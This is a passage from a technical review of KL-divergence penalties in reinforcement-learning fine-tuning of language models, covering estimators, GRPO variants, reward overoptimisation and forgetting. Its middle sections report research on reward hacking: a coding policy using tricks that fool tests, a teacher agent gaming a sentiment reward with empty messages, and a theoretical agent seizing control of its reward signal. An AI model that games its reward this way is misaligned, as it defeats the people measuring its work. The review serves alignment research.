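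Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still. The two models differed greatly from the start, whereas RL fine-tuning normally starts at the reference model. Tang and Munos expect that a long RL run might also show the difference between these gradients, but they did not test this.

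### Training runs with k1 and k3

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They began with a two-parameter model of binary sequences, for which they could calculate the true gradient. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias.

They then trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with the initial model as the reference. They sampled five new responses to each problem from the current policy, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four.

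Training with k1 in the loss was often unstable, even though the penalty's gradient averages to zero and should have had no effect. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at β = 1. (The paper's text lists Qwen at β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption lists it as unstable.) Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra gradient made the updates too noisy. Where training was stable, the scores were similar to those without a penalty.

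With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward, and in both cases smaller values of β gave higher scores.

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better. Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored on average 19.06% higher than k3 in the loss on the science questions and 6.21% higher on the mathematics, in relative terms. For Llama, the relative gains were 3.65% on the science questions and 15.94% on the mathematics. Because only Qwen gained more on the science questions, the results don't show that correcting the gradient generally helps most outside the training domain.

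Comparing k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss at equal β also doesn't show why k1 in the reward did better. The same β can restrict the policy by different amounts, and weaker penalties gave better scores in these runs, so some of the gain might come from a weaker effective penalty rather than an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and entropy of the trained Qwen models. Using k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, while using k1 in the reward led to lower entropy, but they concluded that neither result directly explained the gap. Comparing the models at equal reverse KL, as Tang and Munos did, would help separate the effect of a weaker penalty from that of an unbiased gradient.

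Another test partly supports the bias explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient when the current policy generated the samples. Shah and colleagues tried this with k1 and k3 on Qwen at β = 0.1. Both versions did better than k3 in the loss alone, and so did k1 in the reward alone. k1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was best on the science questions.

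A correct penalty can still do worse than no penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the outputs of short programs from their inputs, or the inputs from the outputs. Training without a KL penalty gave better results than training with any of the penalties at β = 0.1, and k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

### When an older policy wrote the samples

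The derivations above assume that the current policy generated the samples. This is no longer true after the first gradient step on a batch, so k3 becomes biased. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 over tokens that the current policy did not generate is still non-negative, but it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

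PPO and GRPO weight the reward part of the update by the ratio w = π/π_old to correct for sampling from the old policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight and proposed replacing k3 with w·k3 in the loss.

The weight corrects the gradient as well as the value, because w itself depends on the current policy. Its derivative is w·∇log π, so

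∇(w·k3) = w·k3·∇log π + w·(1 − u)·∇log π = w·k1·∇log π

The terms in u cancel, leaving the gradient that k1 would give if it were included in that token's reward. This happens even on the first step, when w equals 1, because the program still differentiates w. If the program treated w as a fixed number, the correction to the gradient would disappear.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model, uses the same weighted k3 in its version of GRPO. It describes the resulting gradient as unbiased and says it differs most from that of ordinary k3 when the policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, ordinary k3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by −49, while the weighted version multiplies it by −3.9 when w is 1. Both make the token more likely, but the update from ordinary k3 is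 more than twelve times as large.

The weighted estimator adjusts for the probability of the current token, but not for the fact that the old policy also wrote the text before it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* explains that an unbiased correction needs the product of the ratios for all tokens up to that point. Over a long response, this product can become very large or very small. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 500 tokens, the product is about 145, and if it is 0.99, the product is about 0.007. Shah and colleagues give the resulting variance as a reason why training programs use per-token ratios in practice. The weighted loss also leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later positions.

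Evidence that the weight improves performance is limited. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty. On AIME 2025, a set of American high-school competition problems, their best version peaked at 52% during training, compared with 47% for DAPO and 41% for GRPO. However, their method also changed the clipping, regularly updated the reference model, and used DAPO's way of selecting training problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the KL term.

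Samples are even older in asynchronous training, where one group of processors generates responses while another updates the model. This keeps the hardware busy, but the model may be several updates ahead of the policy that generated the responses. Shah and colleagues tested asynchronous training with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They set β to 0.005 and used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where higher levels allow older samples.

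No configuration they tested has an unbiased gradient for whole responses in this setting, but the results matched those with fresh samples. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward and without a penalty. A run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10 had the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again outperformed k3 in the loss on every test. The KL penalty stabilised training that otherwise broke down, a benefit it did not have in the runs with fresh samples.

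### Putting k1 into GRPO

Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward, but this is difficult with GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation. Training collapsed on all three of their models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters.

They trace the problem to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass/fail rewards, this division changes the objective for each prompt from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p. A penalty inside the reward is divided too, so it no longer has a fixed weight β.

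Suppose, for example, that all four answers in a group are right. Without a penalty, each has an advantage of zero, and the group has no effect on the update. If their penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their advantages after normalisation are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those in a group with right and wrong answers. Dividing β by 1,000 would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. In their Countdown runs they used Dr. GRPO, a variant that also omits the division.

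Yao and colleagues keep the division but apply it only to the original reward. They then subtract β times the sum of k1 from the current token to the end of the response. This gives each token its own advantage and includes the effect on later tokens that a per-token loss omits. The calculation needs no extra passes through either model because the program already has the log-probabilities.

One argument for using k1 rather than k3 when the penalty is summed over later tokens is that k1 can be negative. A negative k1 raises a token's advantage when the policy has moved towards text that the reference model finds more likely, and a positive k1 lowers it. k3 is never negative, so summing it over later tokens lowers the advantage of every earlier token. Both estimators are unbiased, so the later terms are the same on average, and a constant offset does not change the expected gradient. The argument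 is therefore mainly about noise in individual updates.

The experiments support the method on the largest model but not consistently on the smaller ones. On AIME 2025, the 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method solved 45% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO with the usual KL loss and 27% for GRPO without a penalty. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual KL loss did better, solving 51% compared with the method's 42%.

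The comparison of estimators is also inconclusive. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, k1 scored higher on three of six benchmarks and k3 on the other three, and both averaged about 52%. Yao and colleagues also tried subtracting an average from k3 so that it could be positive or negative. This lowered five of the six scores, which they attribute to their crude estimate of the average.

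## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty can keep a run from ending in severe reward hacking, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means a better model. In the first careful measurements, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Later theoretical work describes policies that exploit a flawed reward while incurring very little KL penalty. It also proposes a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which would penalize some of those policies far more heavily.

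### Why staying close should help

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that a particular model wrote, often the reference model. These comparisons include little text that this model would rarely write, so the reward model scores such text less reliably. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy near the reward model's training distribution and so prevents extreme overoptimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the true quality falls.

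If longer answers tended to be better among the responses people compared, the reward model may reward length without limit, in which case RL will produce rambling answers. A KL penalty discourages these because the reference model rarely produces them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this reasoning into a definition of reward hacking. The definition starts with a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave as human drivers do. But a policy that maximises average speed makes self-driving cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway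 flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so a penalty on unusual behaviour could prevent this.

### Gao and colleagues' gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they could measure overoptimisation without paying for human ratings at every step. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

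They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but the selected responses still have a different distribution from the initial model's. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the two is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is only 10.0. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

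Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with the initial policy's reward set to zero:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward continues to rise. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL of the peak, and RL at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

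Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold reward declined less. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL.

Most of these RL runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one and varied β, the proxy reward at a given KL rose but the gold reward did not change, so the gap between them widened. The penalty also made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping the run early would have done.

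This result comes from one size of policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even the runs without a penalty had some restraint, because PPO's clipping slowed the policy's movement. The penalty can be useful even if it is only early stopping, but a developer without a gold reward has to guess the right β, just as they would have to guess when to stop.

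Laidlaw and colleagues' results look more favourable to the penalty. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. These are medians over five runs, with the best KL coefficient they tried. The penalty prevented reward hacking here, but they compared policies at the end of training, not at equal KL. Early stopping might have done as well, so the two sets of results are compatible.

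### How large a KL budget can the data support?

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' RL formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

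Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

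σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), explains why the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The second exists because M comparisons can reveal something about at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

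Suppose p is 1%. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is about 8.7 nats, so increasing the KL budget above that can't raise the bound. With 30 million comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only about 24%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the reference policy, so their results help with choosing a KL budget, but the researchers didn't retest whether an RL penalty does better than early stopping.

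Changing the strength of the KL penalty during training may also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a schedule that divided the KL coefficient β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. This did notably better than a fixed β, though resetting the reference model did better still.

### Large errors at almost no KL cost

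A KL penalty limits only the average divergence from the reference model, so a few extreme responses can still do a lot of damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty can therefore be useless even when it keeps the divergence close to zero.

They treat the measured reward as a response's true value plus an error. They assume that the error is heavy-tailed among the reference model's responses, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They also assume that the true value is light-tailed, so a small change in the policy can't change the average true value much.

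The policy can then follow the reference model almost always and occasionally give a response with a very large error. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, a heavy tail. The table compares this with a light tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ. In every row, the extreme responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward.

| Size of error | How often the policy produces it | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
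|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the reward high while bringing the KL penalty towards zero by relying on larger and rarer errors. The same is true if the target reward is 1,000 or a million instead of 10. The average true value stays close to the reference model's because the policy behaves as before in nearly every response. The formula for the optimal policy also no longer gives a valid policy, because its normalising sum Z is infinite.

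Light tails rule out this construction, but Kwa and colleagues need further assumptions to prove that the penalty leads to good results. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Assuming that the reward model's errors are independent of a response's true quality is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the responses with the highest measured rewards are mostly mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores. Selecting for ever higher reward therefore gives an average true value no better than at the start.

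To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

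They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, the theorem's way of gaining high reward with little KL divergence doesn't seem to be available, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured, which light tails do not explain, occurred because the error and the true value were dependent. Features that mislead a reward model may also make a response worse. Kwa and colleagues add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

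The theorem also concerns which policies exist, not which one RL will find. A response that the reference model gives once in a billion tries is unlikely to turn up in training, although the policy could reach it through a series of less extreme responses.

### A reference model is only an imitation

The case for the penalty assumes that behaviour close to the reference model is acceptable. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption for reference models that predict what trusted people would do.

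Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training a model to imitate people makes KL(people‖model) small. If people never take a harmful action but the model takes it 1% of the time, that divergence is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has no KL penalty, even though KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

Their main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, gives shorter programs more weight to begin with, and updates the weights as it observes actions. The argument then runs as follows:

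1. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator cannot rule out behaviour that the people would never choose. For every hypothesis that fits the data, another one makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then switches to different behaviour.
2. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits of program, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The data can't lower this ratio until the event happens.
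3. A policy that maximises reward can have a short description, such as "search for the actions with the highest reward". Δ may therefore be small.
4. An RL agent can wait for the event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. It pays a one-off KL cost for the switch. After that, the imitator expects the new behaviour too, so continuing it costs little.

For example, 20 extra bits leave the second hypothesis with about a millionth of the weight. Raising that weight to near certainty adds about 14 nats of KL divergence, no matter how long the agent then continues the behaviour. More training data helps very slowly, because the probability assigned to simple events that have never happened before falls very slowly. If high reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, the KL limit has to be very small to be safe.

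Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The RL agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They first tried a fixed β, but either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

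The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because students tended to stay silent when the teacher did, and an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, since Mixtral itself continued the pattern after that. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

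A KL budget that is small per token can still be large enough in total for an agent to switch to sending empty messages. A 20-nat budget, for example, is less than 0.08 nats per token of conversation. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can use a small budget to lock a model into a simple, unhelpful pattern. It doesn't test the third step of the argument, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, and a silent teacher is very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward.

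Their proposed remedy changes the reference model instead of the penalty. A "pessimistic" imitator would give each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, and would use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Any policy would then be at least as close to the trusted people as it is to this imitator. But nobody has a practical way to build one, and the need for human help could be a serious drawback.

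### Chi-squared divergence

Another remedy is a penalty that grows faster when the policy favours rare responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1

(Some papers halve this, which only rescales the coefficient.) The difference is easiest to see when we raise the probability of a single response and scale down the others so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

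| Change in the response's probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| From one in a billion to 1% | 0.151 | 100,000 |

Chi-squared is about twice the KL for the common response, but over a thousand times the KL for the one-in-a-million response. Halving the chi-squared coefficient would make the two penalties about equal for the common response, but the chi-squared penalty would still be about 600 times larger for the rare one.

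The last row has the same KL as the heavy-tailed exploit with errors above 1,000. More generally, the increase in average reward is at most σ√χ², where σ is now the standard deviation of the measured reward under the reference model. When σ is finite, a policy can't gain unlimited reward while keeping the chi-squared divergence tiny. But some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite standard deviation, and the exploit can still work on those.

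*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) gives a reason to use the chi-squared divergence (χ²) with ordinary reward models as well. A reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, multiplied by √(1 + χ²). In the one-in-a-million example, the average error on the policy's responses could therefore be about ten times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's, even though the KL divergence is only 0.082 nats, which suggests that the policy has hardly moved.

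They illustrate the difference with four possible responses. In one version of the example, the reference model gives a safe response (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a good one (reward 1) 5% of the time, a bad one (reward 0) 5% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) the remaining 40%. The preference data happen to contain neither the good response nor the bad one, and the reward model gives the bad response 1 and the good one 0.

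At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum gives the bad response 94% of the time, and its true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces the frequency of the bad response to 26% and raises the true reward to 0.36. Part of this gap is because the combined penalty is stronger. With the best β for each, the true reward is about 0.34 for the KL penalty and 0.37 for the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that this advantage becomes more important as the dataset grows and the good and bad responses become rarer, because no choice of β then makes learning with the KL penalty alone efficient.

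Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r)·(gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

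In the language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty. This difference is small, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.27 with the KL penalty and 0.07 with chi-squared. Either penalty was far better than none.

Chi-squared also makes rare good behaviour harder to learn because, like KL, it penalises a rare solution as much as an equally rare exploit. On the earlier problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the filtered model, which keeps only the right answers, has a chi-squared divergence of 99, compared with a KL of 4.6 nats. For the gain in success rate to outweigh the penalty, β would have to be below about 0.21 with KL, but below 0.01 with chi-squared.

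### When the reward is a program

The original case for the KL penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers, because the program has no training distribution and doesn't become less accurate just because the policy's text is unusual. Gao and colleagues' curves describe learned reward models and may not apply to such programs.

Pass/fail rewards also prevent catastrophic Goodhart, since no error can be larger than 1. A policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model can raise its pass rate by at most 10 percentage points. But some rewards are unbounded, and Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is its profit. Financial returns have heavy tails, and capping the reward would remove the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

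A bounded reward can still be wrong. Suppose that a coding model passes a set of tests 1% of the time, and that one in ten of those passes uses a trick that fools the tests instead of a genuine solution. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so one pass in ten is a trick at every β. At β = 0.3, the pass rate rises to 22% and the share of all responses that are tricks rises from 0.1% to 2.2%. The penalty limits tricks only by limiting all passes. A chi-squared penalty has the same weakness, because its optimal policy also multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

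Training may make the proportion worse. In Dymetman's small experiments, policies with a low β concentrated on a few of the right answers, and a policy could concentrate on the trick in the same way. Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies here, because its only assumptions are that the reward is imperfect and that some simple behaviour exploits it.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a smaller KL limit still leaves the model maximising a flawed reward, and that improving the reward is a more direct solution. In the coding example, that means writing a test that the trick would fail.

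For agents that act over many steps, penalising each action's divergence from the base policy can also miss the harm. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simulated insulin controller with a hand-written reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was −72,600, and training with no penalty reduced it to −599,000. Training with a KL penalty on the actions gave −73,400, no better than the base policy, while a chi-squared penalty on the combined distribution of patient states and actions gave −47,600. Penalising divergence in actions is equivalent to penalising it in states and actions together for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or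 hold long conversations.

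## Does a KL penalty preserve what the reward does not test?

A KL penalty preserves some of what the reward doesn't test, but not reliably. It directly limits changes only in the model's responses to the training prompts. In experiments, training on the model's own samples and continuing to train on old tasks have usually done more than the penalty to prevent forgetting.

### Training prompts and everything else

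Drift is a change in behaviour that the reward neither specifies nor measures. A model trained on maths problems might get worse at translation, change its writing style, mix languages in one answer or write reasoning that people can't follow. A program that checks only the final answer detects none of these changes. Unlike reward hacking, drift doesn't have to raise the reward and can be a side effect of learning something else.

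The KL penalty covers the whole response to each training prompt, so it penalises a new writing style even when the answer is right. The objective has no term for any other prompt. If every training prompt is a maths problem, a policy that can no longer translate French scores the same as one that still can, as long as both respond to the maths problems in the same way.

The penalty can still affect translation, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that changes the maths responses less may also change the translations less. Shah and colleagues saw an example of such an indirect effect when they trained only on maths problems and the science scores varied with the KL estimator.

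*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a case where the indirect effect was too weak to help. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-8B to imitate a dataset of responses to financial or science questions. They added a reverse KL penalty towards the original model, with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. On five other benchmarks, weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged. Stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring the old skills. The result may not carry over to RL, where the model trains on its own responses.

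### Benchmark regressions in InstructGPT

InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following instructions, got worse at public benchmarks of language tasks despite being trained with a KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's demonstrations, then used PPO with a learned reward and a KL penalty towards the supervised model. They added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

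The researchers tried much larger KL coefficients, but the remedy they adopted was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text. This adds a third term to the objective:

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + γ·E_pretrain[log π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the new term. The term rises when the model predicts ordinary text well. Apart from a constant, it is a forward KL penalty with the pretraining data in place of the reference model's samples. It therefore covers many kinds of text that never come up in the RL prompts.

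Adding the pretraining term made little difference to which answers human judges preferred on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ratings on prompts like those in training can therefore miss a loss of skill that shows up on other benchmarks.

### Less forgetting without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use. For RL they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common-sense reasoning, instruction following and coding.

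Because the training settings affect both learning and forgetting, the study trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, especially in maths.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a toy task small enough that they could train a network on it to convergence. The network first learned to classify images of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes.

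The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured only on digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL, the direction of the usual penalty, explained 93%. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisier measurements. (Lambert quotes the 96% in his lecture without mentioning that it comes from the toy task.)

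These correlations alone don't show that reducing the divergence reduces forgetting, but another experiment on the toy task supports that claim. Each digit has several correct labels, so the researchers could calculate which mix of correct labels was closest in KL to the original network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on that mix caused even less forgetting than RL. Other methods can therefore retain as much as RL does if they lead to a policy close to the original.

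Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL stays close to the original model because it trains on the model's own samples. In their test on the science questions, GRPO and a simplified REINFORCE that trained only on right answers both preserved the old skills well. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting, and so did SimPO, which trains on both right and wrong answers from other sources. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain why the old skills survived.

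They also prove that, with pass/fail rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy that has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that are always right. If the network can represent every policy, this is Dymetman's filtered model. The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding wrong answers and refitting the policy to the right ones. Ordinary gradient updates can miss this policy even when the network can represent it, as happened in Dymetman's small experiments.

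*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that the KL penalty does not explain why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning could avoid much of the forgetting if the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts).

RL evidently doesn't need a penalty to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, but a penalty might still reduce its forgetting further. The findings may not apply to every RL run, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models or RL on samples from older policies, as in asynchronous training.

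### The same training with and without the penalty

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, on seven sets of visual questions, one after another. After the last set, GRPO averaged 60.0% accuracy across all seven with the penalty (β = 0.01) and 59.5% without it. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 54.0%.

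They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason RL preserves earlier tasks. But without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. The 59.5% therefore describes the attempts that eventually succeeded.

The penalty made more difference on general benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the model's scores, in per cent, when it reasons first and when it answers directly. MMMU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning, and POPE tests whether the model claims to see objects that are not in an image.

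| Benchmark | Style of answer | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Reasoning first | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU | Direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning first | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE | Reasoning first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE | Direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Scores were higher with the penalty in four of the six rows, but only one of those four gaps is large. Without the penalty, the model's POPE score was 14 points lower when it reasoned first, but higher when it answered directly. These results are the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can protect untested behaviour, though they come from one model and one value of β.

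The same experiments show that a KL penalty is not enough to preserve what the reward does not test. Lai and colleagues also trained the model with ReMax, an RL algorithm that uses the reward of the model's most likely response as the baseline. With the same β of 0.01, the model's MMLU-Pro score with reasoning fell from 47.5% to 35.4%.

### Preserving only the right answers

An ordinary KL penalty preserves mistakes as well as skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a proposal from August, shows this by splitting the forward KL into three parts. If the reference model's success rate on a prompt is p, then

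KL(π_ref‖π) = KL between the success rates + p·KL among right answers + (1 − p)·KL among wrong answers

The first part penalises any change in the success rate, including an improvement. The last part penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the wrong answers. Its weight is 0.99 on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time. The proposed penalty, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), uses only the KL among right answers.

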